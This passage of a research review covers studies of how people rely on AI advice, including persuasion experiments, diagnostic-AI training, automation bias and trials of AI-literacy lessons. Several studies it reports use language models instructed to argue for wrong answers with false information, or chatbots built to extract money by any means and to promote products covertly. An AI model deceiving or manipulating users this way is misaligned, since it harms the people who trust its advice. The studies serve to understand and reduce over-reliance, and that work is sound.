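In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations instead of scores. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

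The adviser was usually a language model, first GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time (the helpful assistant), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so that Jones and colleagues could measure how much its record mattered. In some conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

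The table gives the share of participants who switched to the language model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Participant unsure; advice right for about half | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Same as experiment 1 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, about half in conversations) | Participant confident and right; advice always wrong | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
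| 3 | Same | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 online participants with a language model) | Participant confident; advice right for about half | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed a helpful assistant much more often than an unhelpful one. In experiment 3 the rates were 67% and 21%, but in both cases following the assistant was a mistake. Participants had first answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and those who followed the assistant changed to a wrong answer. The helpful assistant's good record made its one piece of bad advice more persuasive.

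Switching to the assistant's answer was still a reasonable choice. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The helpful assistant had just been right four times out of four, including on two questions where the participant had been confidently wrong. Under Passi and colleagues' standard, which judges a person's strategy, many of these participants probably did not over-rely on the assistant, although a standard based on outcomes counts every switch as over-reliance.

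A bad record had less effect when people had no firm answer of their own. In experiment 1, participants' average confidence in their original answer to the fifth question was 21%, and the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61% of them after feedback had exposed four errors in a row. The same group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, another case in which stated trust and reliance did not match.

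Experiments 1 and 4 found no statistically significant evidence that participants could tell the assistant's right advice from its wrong advice. In experiment 1, they followed right advice 76% of the time and wrong advice 82% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback had changed how often they followed each assistant without making them detectably better at choosing which of its answers to follow. In experiment 4, where participants were more confident in their original answers, they followed the language model's right advice 78% of the time and its wrong advice 63% of the time. This difference (a d′ of about 0.4) fell just short of statistical significance.

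Li and Steyvers's participants did far better because each answer came with a number showing whether it was probably right. In the conversations, participants had the assistant's overall record and its arguments, which sounded convincing on both sides. Learning an assistant's record therefore helps people choose between two assistants more than it helps them use one that is occasionally wrong.

### What happens without feedback

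Without feedback, the assistant's accuracy had no detectable effect on how many participants it persuaded. In experiment 2, the helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants, respectively. Experiment 3, which assigned feedback at random, confirmed the pattern. In that experiment, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong.

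Participants had noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of experiment 2, which covered questions they felt sure about, they sided with the helpful assistant in 83% of disagreements and with the unhelpful one in 53%. They also said afterwards that the unhelpful assistant had been wrong more often. But they didn't rely on it less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) draws a similar distinction between feedback that fails to change a belief and a belief that changes without affecting reliance.

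People who get no feedback can use agreement as a substitute, trusting an adviser who often says what they already think. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives a formula for how well this should work on questions with two possible answers. If the person and the adviser make their judgements independently, then:

agreement rate = (person's accuracy × adviser's accuracy) + (person's error rate × adviser's error rate)

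Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is 90% accurate in 66% of cases, and with one who is 60% accurate in 54% of cases. The better adviser agrees more often, so agreement is useful evidence of an adviser's accuracy. But someone who is right only half the time will agree with every adviser in 50% of cases, and someone who is right less often than that will agree less with better advisers. Agreement is therefore a useful guide only for people who already know something about the subject.

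Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Participants had been wrong about two of the first four questions, and the assistant agreed with them on two of the four regardless of how many it got right. In everyday use, a person with some knowledge would have slightly more evidence than these participants had. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on "over 21" or "under 21" recommendations from an AI, also gave participants no feedback, and they showed no learning overall.

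Few experiments vary feedback directly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only ten gave outcome feedback in any condition, and none varied whether participants received it. The typical study had one session of 30 trials and no practice.

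The re-analysis compared each human–AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Combinations did worse than that benchmark in studies without feedback (a standardised difference of −0.17) and slightly better in studies with it (0.12), although neither result was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the explanations were any good. But these comparisons are between studies with different tasks, so something other than feedback may explain the gap. In experiment 3, Jones and colleagues gave feedback to a random half of participants, which is much stronger evidence that feedback caused the difference.

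### First contact and human advisers

Jones and colleagues found that trust in a new assistant was high from the beginning. In experiment 4, the language model won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before participants knew anything about its record. After four correct answers it won 90%, an increase that was not statistically significant. After a mixed record it won 55%.

This comparison may understate how much a good record can increase trust. The advice was right more often in the first conversations than in the last, which made the early advice easier to accept. When Jones and colleagues used only first conversations in which the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, the increase was from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and a broader version gave a weaker result. Users seem to lose more trust after bad experiences than they gain after good ones,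 which makes feedback about errors especially important.

Some participants in experiment 4 talked to another participant instead of a language model. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, human advisers won 65% of the time and language models won 83%. When the adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, human advisers won 50% of the time and language models won 83%. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to a language model guessed correctly. A helpful record made only language models more persuasive. Human advisers persuaded 51% of participants after a helpful record and 45% after a mixed one, with no detectable difference between the two.

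The human advisers were ordinary online participants arguing for answers they had not chosen, so the experiment does not compare AI with doctors or teachers. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might reasonably have attributed this to luck. Participants followed human advisers 65% of the time when the advisers were right and 33% when they were wrong. This gap was wider than the one for the language model, but not significantly so.

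The setting probably made the assistants more persuasive than usual. They were instructed to persuade, with false information if necessary, whereas most assistants' errors are accidental. Participants also earned nothing extra for accuracy. On the other hand, the interface in the first three experiments resembled an ordinary messaging app, and conversations in experiment 1 lasted only about a minute on average.

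### Practice with a diagnostic AI

In *Tool or Tutor?*, He, Li and Puranam (2025) studied 336 medical trainees in China who were new to reading chest scans. The trainees learned from examples rather than from feedback on their own decisions. After an hour's lecture, they all watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop included annotations from a predictive AI, which outlined each nodule, listed its measurements and gave a probability of cancer. The trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans, with or without help from the AI, which classified 25 of them correctly.

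Among trainees who had the AI's help with the new scans, those from the AI workshop diagnosed 81.3% correctly and those from the ordinary workshop 75.5%. He and colleagues argue that the AI workshop helped trainees judge when to follow the AI. The evidence for this is mixed:

| Trainees with AI help on the new scans | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Disagreed with the AI when it was wrong |
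|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workshop | 22.8% | 66.7% |
| AI workshop | 15.5% | 65.5% |

The AI workshop led trainees to accept more right advice, and they rejected wrong advice about as often as before. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong therefore improved modestly, with d′ rising from about 1.2 to 1.4. An experiment measuring only over-reliance would have missed this improvement. The figures for wrong advice come from only five scans, so they may depend on the peculiarities of those cases.

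He and colleagues also report that the AI workshop helped trainees reject wrong advice (81.2% of the time, compared with 70.5%), but this result depends on a different definition of wrong, which counts the AI as predicting cancer only when it gives a probability of at least 95%. By that rule, 13 of the AI's 30 classifications are wrong, and at least eight of those are cancers to which it gave a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw a probability of 80% and correctly diagnosed cancer would count as having rejected wrong advice. The result may therefore show mainly that the AI workshop helped trainees find more cancers.

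The trainees were learning about radiology as well as the AI. Among those who diagnosed the new scans alone, the AI workshop raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.0%. Some of the improvement in handling the AI's advice may therefore come from better medical knowledge.

In a second study of 240 trainees, one group used the AI for 15 scans and then diagnosed another 15 without it. They got 87.7% of the second set right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never used it. While using the AI, the first group disagreed with 75.6% of its wrong classifications and 13.8% of its right ones, so they were already selective. He and colleagues did not test whether the group became more selective with practice, and no other group in the study used the AI on the scans.

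Both studies used an AI that classifies images, and the scan stayed on the screen beside the AI's prediction. He et al. caution that the results may not apply to generative AI, where users can copy an answer without examining the evidence.

### Meeting failures in automation training

Researchers studied how to train people to use unreliable machines long before chatbots existed. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from a warning. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check the system. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

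The aid later missed another fault during the test. Of the students who had experienced failures in training, 18% did not notice it in time, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed a second fault in the test, the figures were 18% and 22%. The students who had only heard the warning seem to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

This lesson did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become functionally specific. These very small experiments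 suggest that a chatbot user who discovers an invented citation may start checking citations but still accept faulty arithmetic.

Checking did not always help either, as a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The 2008 experiment is a partial exception, because experience of missed alarms reduced one kind of error when the first alarm failed.

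### What the confidence task leaves out

Li and Steyvers's experiment demonstrates learning most clearly, but it does so by removing most of what makes real answers hard to judge. One simplification is that their AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly for anyone who knew the rule. The typical language-model score described earlier ranks a right answer above a wrong one only about 71% of the time. If such scores followed normal curves of equal spread, even someone who knew the best rule would judge only about 65% of answers correctly in the same task, instead of 97%. People would also take longer to learn such a weak pattern from feedback.

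A confidence score alone also gives people no argument to read or challenge. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a one-line hint naming the answer persuaded 17% of the participants who received it in the final trial, compared with 42% for a conversation. But conversation could help people as well as mislead them. During the first four trials without feedback, the assistant persuaded people in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, while hints were about equally persuasive whether right or wrong. Arguments apparently helped people spot false claims, but mainly when they were already confident. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that right advice from a language model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than wrong advice for people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more for people who were 50% confident.

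Li and Steyvers's participants also had no answer of their own to weigh against the AI's. People deciding whether to overrule an AI usually have to compare its chance of being right with their own, and feedback seems to be a poor way to teach them how confident to be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which outcome feedback did not bring people's certainty closer to their accuracy, and tests an alternative. In the experiment, 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be cancerous. They made 100 judgements with feedback, then practised with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone.

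In the feedback phase, participants gave probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more, in almost half of their judgements, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. Practice with the AI made their judgements less extreme and better calibrated only when it displayed cautious probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Calibration did not improve among those who saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, or labels with no probability. The cautious display gave no detectable advantage in telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. Participants who saw it learned to be less certain overall, which may help them decide when to defer to an AI but would not help them identify which of their own answers were wrong.

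### How often ordinary use reveals the answer

Jones and colleagues argue that people seldom get prompt, clear feedback on a chatbot's advice. People usually ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear, and a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's help. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Programming is a better setting for learning because code that fails to run exposes an error within seconds, although code that runs can still be wrong.

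Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and its user finds out whether it was right for one answer in ten. On average, the user will learn of one error in every 200 answers, and would need 5,000 answers to learn of 25. A new version could well replace the chatbot before then.

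The feedback that users do get is also selective, since they tend to miss convincing errors. In Li and Steyvers's model, a user who mistakes an error for a right answer would record *g* = 1 and trust the AI more. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user notices half of the errors, it will appear to be right 90% of the time, and more practice will only make the user surer of the wrong figure. Too much suspicion can also go uncorrected, because someone who rejects a right answer and moves on may never find out that it was right.

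## Trials of AI-literacy texts, workshops and courses

Good teaching might help people learn when to trust AI without seeing the thousands of answers they would need to learn this from everyday use. Researchers have tested lessons ranging from a few sentences of advice to a 20-hour course for doctors. Short warnings can make people sceptical of AI answers in general. A practical workshop did somewhat better. The trials of the 20-hour course did not compare doctors who took it with doctors who didn't.

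### Texts and instructions that take minutes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) cite two encouraging early results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning readers that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute AI-literacy text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is what better discrimination would produce. Earlier experiments had used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot, so Puppart and Aru tested a text about ChatGPT.

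The participants were 36 Estonian students in the last year of secondary school. Nineteen read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, described its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave advice on using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The first group read for an average of 4.3 minutes and the second for 0.9 minutes. Each student then saw eight mathematical puzzles with GPT-4o's solutions, four of which were wrong. Students who rejected a solution chose from four other answers.

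| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the one in over-reliance was not. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 for students who read the full text and 0.7 for the others. Reading about ChatGPT's faults seems to have made students more reluctant to accept its answers and, if anything, worse at telling which were right.

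These results are uncertain because the study had so few students. The under-reliance result comes from 41 rejections of right answers, 31 of which involved two puzzles. Calculations from the reported averages suggest that the text could have lowered over-reliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13, and could have raised under-reliance by 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students for skimming the full text. This rule removed people from only one group and may have left it with the more conscientious readers.

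A general aversion to ChatGPT, caused by the text, is still a reasonable explanation for the rise in under-reliance. Puppart and Aru doubt it because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But the plausible range for the change in over-reliance includes a fall of 18 points, which would match the rise in under-reliance.

The students also had trouble checking the solutions. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. When students rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), not much better than the 25% they would have got by guessing. Taking longer didn't clearly help them tell right solutions from wrong ones. Students who spent more time on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of right solutions.

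In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested an instruction to stay sceptical with 131 people, who either sorted geometric shapes into two types or distinguished real images from AI-generated ones. Participants first worked alone. In a second session they received advice that the researchers had constructed but presented as coming from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the beginning and end of the session, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% in between.

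Before the second session, all participants learned that the AI performed well but could make mistakes. One group also read that human intuition helps in spotting errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Peters and Scharlau then measured how much the advice changed each person's ability to classify the images, expressed as d′. Right advice raised d′ slightly less in the cautioned group (by 1.4) than in the other group (by 1.5). Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 in the cautioned group and 0.68 in the other, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the cautioned group was better protected from wrong advice.

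Overall, the instruction worsened performance very slightly. The cautioned group accepted 76.8% of all advice and the other group 77.8%. Results varied between the four versions of the experiment (two tasks, each done in a laboratory and online), and in one version the caution appeared to help. The experiment is better evidence that a general instruction to be sceptical does not help than that it does serious harm.

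Instruction can also lead people to follow AI more. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) compared business consultants working without AI, with GPT-4, and with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was a business case chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 about 70%, and those who also had the introduction 60%. Learning to write prompts may have made consultants more willing to accept GPT-4's answers, but a single task on which the AI was wrong can't show whether they became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

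### An animation and a role-playing tutorial

Another approach is to teach people which questions to give a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested brief health-literacy materials on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. All three groups rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try").

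| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The higher-risk questions were requests for ChatGPT to interpret a blood test, advise on a specific treatment or say whether symptoms required seeing a doctor. Lower-risk questions included what a blood test measures and general information about an illness. People who saw the materials became less willing to ask the higher-risk questions, but their willingness to ask the lower-risk ones did not change. In Lee and See's terms, their intentions became more functionally specific, even though their overall trust fell.

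That is more selective than blanket scepticism, but Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, which may not carry over into behaviour. The materials also aimed to teach people which questions were risky, so the scores may partly reflect memory of the lesson. Participants did not judge any ChatGPT answers, so the trial cannot show whether they became better at recognising wrong ones, or whether the answers they planned to avoid would have been wrong.

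In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used active learning instead. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, users play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers and then choose between pairs of acceptable responses to earn a reward. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to the tutorial or a video on the history of AI.

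Participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels while promoting particular ones. People who had completed the tutorial had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. If 50% of people would otherwise have gone along, for example, that would reduce the share to about 37%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds ran from 4% to 65%, so its size is very uncertain. Participants knew that the scenarios were simulated and that they would not lose any money.

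Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. They also report some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 compared with $63 on average) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 compared with $61). Fan and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and they cover only the people the chatbots persuaded. Refusing a request is also a different skill from recognising a wrong answer, so the trial provides only indirect evidence on calibration.

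### A two-hour workshop for school pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed classroom trial of a practical lesson, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text, why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why fluent wording is not a reason to accept them. They discussed common faults in answers as a class, then practised in small groups. For each exercise, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

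The practice exercises did not cover the science problems in the test two days later, which makes the workshop relevant to the later question of transfer. In the test, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it each had 90 minutes to solve six problems with a chatbot. The problems were on paper so that pupils could not paste them into the chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Without telling the pupils, Clerc and colleagues had left important information out of half of the prompts, so those prompts were likely to produce generic or incomplete answers.

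| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a weak suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils clearly used fewer suggested prompts overall, but it is unclear whether they were better at picking out the weak ones. They used fewer weak prompts than pupils without the workshop, and the small difference for good prompts was not statistically significant. To show that the workshop made pupils more selective, Clerc and colleagues needed evidence that it affected weak prompts more than good ones, and this interaction was not significant (p = 0.228). They also calculated d′ for the prompts, which averaged 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.150).

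The difference in follow-up questions was larger and much less likely to be due to chance. Asking them is a useful habit, since a pupil can often improve an incomplete answer by asking for what is missing. But the comparison includes only pupils who had accepted a weak prompt, and the workshop had changed which pupils did so. It also leaves out answers to good prompts, so it can't show whether workshop pupils asked more questions only when they needed to.

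The strongest evidence that pupils could tell good answers from bad comes from their judgements of the chatbot's answers. When pupils used the suggested prompts, their judgements of whether the answer was correct depended on the quality of the prompt, and significantly more so in the workshop group (p = 0.012). Clerc and colleagues interpret this stronger link as more accurate judgement. To protect privacy, they did not collect the conversations, so they could not grade the answer each pupil saw. They checked separately that weak prompts tended to produce poor answers and good prompts good ones, so prompt quality is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for answer quality.

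The workshop also seems to have helped pupils write their own prompts. In the control group, pupils scored about 4.3 points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on those where they used it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. Control pupils may have rejected good prompts without knowing which information they needed to keep. This is a practical downside of scepticism that would not show up in counts of accepted and rejected answers.

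Weaknesses in the design could have produced some of these differences. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not pupils at random, and did not measure science ability beforehand, so one class may have been stronger or had a better teacher. Their main statistical models allowed for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between classmates, which can make results look more certain than they are.

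Absences may also have skewed the comparison. Of the 162 pupils who initially took part, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. Pupils had to be present on two days to count in the workshop group but on only one to count in the control group. If the missing pupils tended to be weaker or less interested, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The control group also had no alternative lesson, so some of the workshop group's advantage may have come from using a chatbot two days earlier or from guessing what the researchers wanted.

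### Whether literacy questionnaires predict behaviour

Questionnaire scores in these trials were poor guides to what people did. Clerc and colleagues gave pupils one questionnaire about their views and knowledge of generative AI and another about how well they monitored their own thinking. Neither score predicted how pupils handled prompts and answers (the correlations with final performance were 0.01 and 0.04). With 116 pupils, a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a weak relationship but not a moderate one. The workshop also had little effect on pupils' answers to the AI questionnaire, although those who attended behaved differently from the control group.

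Fan and colleagues found the same gap between questionnaires and behaviour among adults. Their tutorial raised self-rated AI literacy to 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the control group. But people with higher scores were no more likely to resist the chatbots, and the rise in literacy did not explain the tutorial's effect. Trust ratings did not predict resistance either. They fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though only the tutorial group became more resistant to persuasion.

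In Puppart and Aru's study in Estonia, students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely than those who read only the introduction, but they did not use its answers better. The questionnaire alone might have made the text look like a success. Students did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations, even though much of the text covered them. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these.

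Other studies have found links between self-reports and behaviour. Clerc and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which pupils who were more critical of AI, or who said they monitored their own thinking, behaved in ways that led to better answers. Puppart and Aru cite Jacobs and colleagues' 2021 study of clinicians choosing treatments. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Following the AI more often is not necessarily over-reliance, though, because some of its recommendations may be right.

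The questionnaires also measured different things. The one for French pupils covered attitudes, trust and perceived usefulness as well as knowledge, and nobody had formally validated it for their age group. The literacy scale in the role-playing trial asked people to rate their own abilities. A test of what people know might predict behaviour better than either. Until someone shows that it does, higher questionnaire scores after a lesson are not evidence that people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

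### Medical students and doctors

Some medical schools have started to combine teaching about AI with practice on cases. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. The students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case and ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. The students who had done worst before using the chatbot gained most.

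Students whose scores rose or fell reported more influence from the AI than students whose scores stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had affected their reasoning but not whether it had helped. The exercise does not show what the lecture contributed, because all the students heard it and the published summary describes no control group. Some scores might also have changed because students considered the case a second time, and those with the lowest scores had the most room to improve.

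The longest course in these studies lasted 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed the course. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations offered to a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest of new research.

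Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with some erroneous recommendations averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, but the second group saw errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by an average of about 28 points.

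These results show that people can finish a substantial course on AI and still be vulnerable to its mistakes. Because every participant had taken the course, we can't tell whether it reduced that vulnerability. Without the training, physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have lost the same 14.

A trial of the training itself would randomly assign physicians to take the course or wait, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong recommendations. The results would favour the course if the trained physicians lost less from wrong recommendations than the waiting group did, but benefited as much from right ones.

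Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that wrong information misleads people in any consultation. A physician who hears a mistaken opinion from a colleague may also make a worse diagnosis. The result fits the definition of automation bias, because the physicians had the case descriptions and other resources in front of them and so had some chance to notice the errors. But the trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it cannot show that the errors were more persuasive because they came from a machine.

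In their reply, they also argue that blanket scepticism is the wrong goal. Another trial by Qazi's team shows how much worse physicians could do if they ignored the model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed a similar set of cases. Those with access to both GPT-4o and conventional resources scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points.

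That gain is a large benefit of access to GPT-4o, but training alone did not cause it, and it may not have depended on training at all. According to the trial's public registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all the physicians were to complete at least 10 hours of training, and the trial would test the effect of giving them access to ChatGPT. Qazi's university, LUMS in Lahore, confirms that all the participants completed 20 hours.

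Later accounts have blurred this distinction. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk on the research, attributes the 27.5-point improvement to an AI-literacy intervention. It also describes the comparison group in the error trial as unassisted, although that group could consult error-free recommendations. The four trials of AI-assisted diagnosis, including two described below, compared the following groups:

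| Trial | AI training | What differed between the groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | No comparable course | Access to GPT-4 | 76% with access, 74% without |
| Qazi's team, access trial | Everyone | Access to GPT-4o | 71.4% with access, 42.6% without |
| Qazi's team, error trial | Everyone | Errors in half of one group's recommendations | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
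| Qazi's team, accuracy cues, 2026 | Everyone | Cues about the accuracy of the advice | 7.6 points higher with cues |

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested GPT-4 with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Pakistani physicians in the other access trial had taken a course and gained far more, but comparing the two trials may not give a reliable estimate of the effect of training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, citing other recent work, that AI support may bring larger benefits when it is paired with literacy training.

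The Pakistani physicians scored only 43% without AI, but having more room to improve does not fully explain their larger gain. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, and physicians with access to the model gained about an eighth of that difference. In the Pakistani trial, the difference was about 39 points, and physicians with access gained about 70% of it.

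Training may explain part of this difference, but the trials also used different models and recruited physicians in different health systems. Physicians who find a case difficult have good reason to follow an accurate model more often, whether or not they have taken a course. And because GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, accepting more of its advice would probably have improved their average. A gain in such a trial is therefore not evidence that physicians got better at telling good advice from bad. They did have some opportunity to tell them apart, as LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed.

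The team's latest trial tested help given while physicians were using AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw cues about the accuracy of the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Training had evidently left room for improvement, but the trial again had no untrained group.

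### Why the results differ

Pupils in the French workshop tried out prompts, judged the answers and made corrections, while the Estonian students only read a text. But the workshop also lasted nearly 30 times as long, involved younger pupils and tested different behaviour. Morrill and Noetel's text reportedly worked without such practice. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to teach two groups the same content and let only one of them apply it. The spacecraft simulation described earlier came close to this design, and students who experienced failures in training benefited more than those who were only warned.

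The comparison group also affects the size of the result. Fan and colleagues compared their tutorial with a video that also discussed AI's limitations, so the difference between the groups would leave out any benefit the lessons shared. Clerc and colleagues compared their workshop with no lesson, so their result would reflect every benefit of attending, including extra time with a chatbot. The physicians' trials had no untaught group, so they could not measure the effect of teaching.

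The trials' findings also depend on which outcomes they measured. Puppart and Aru recorded whether students accepted right and wrong answers, so they could see that under-reliance rose. Clerc and colleagues mainly recorded how pupils managed a conversation, and a pupil can learn to ask more questions without getting much better at spotting errors. Fan and colleagues measured resistance to persuasion, which people can show just by being generally reluctant to comply. If the trial had included a chatbot whose requests people clearly ought to accept, the same reluctance might have counted as a failure.

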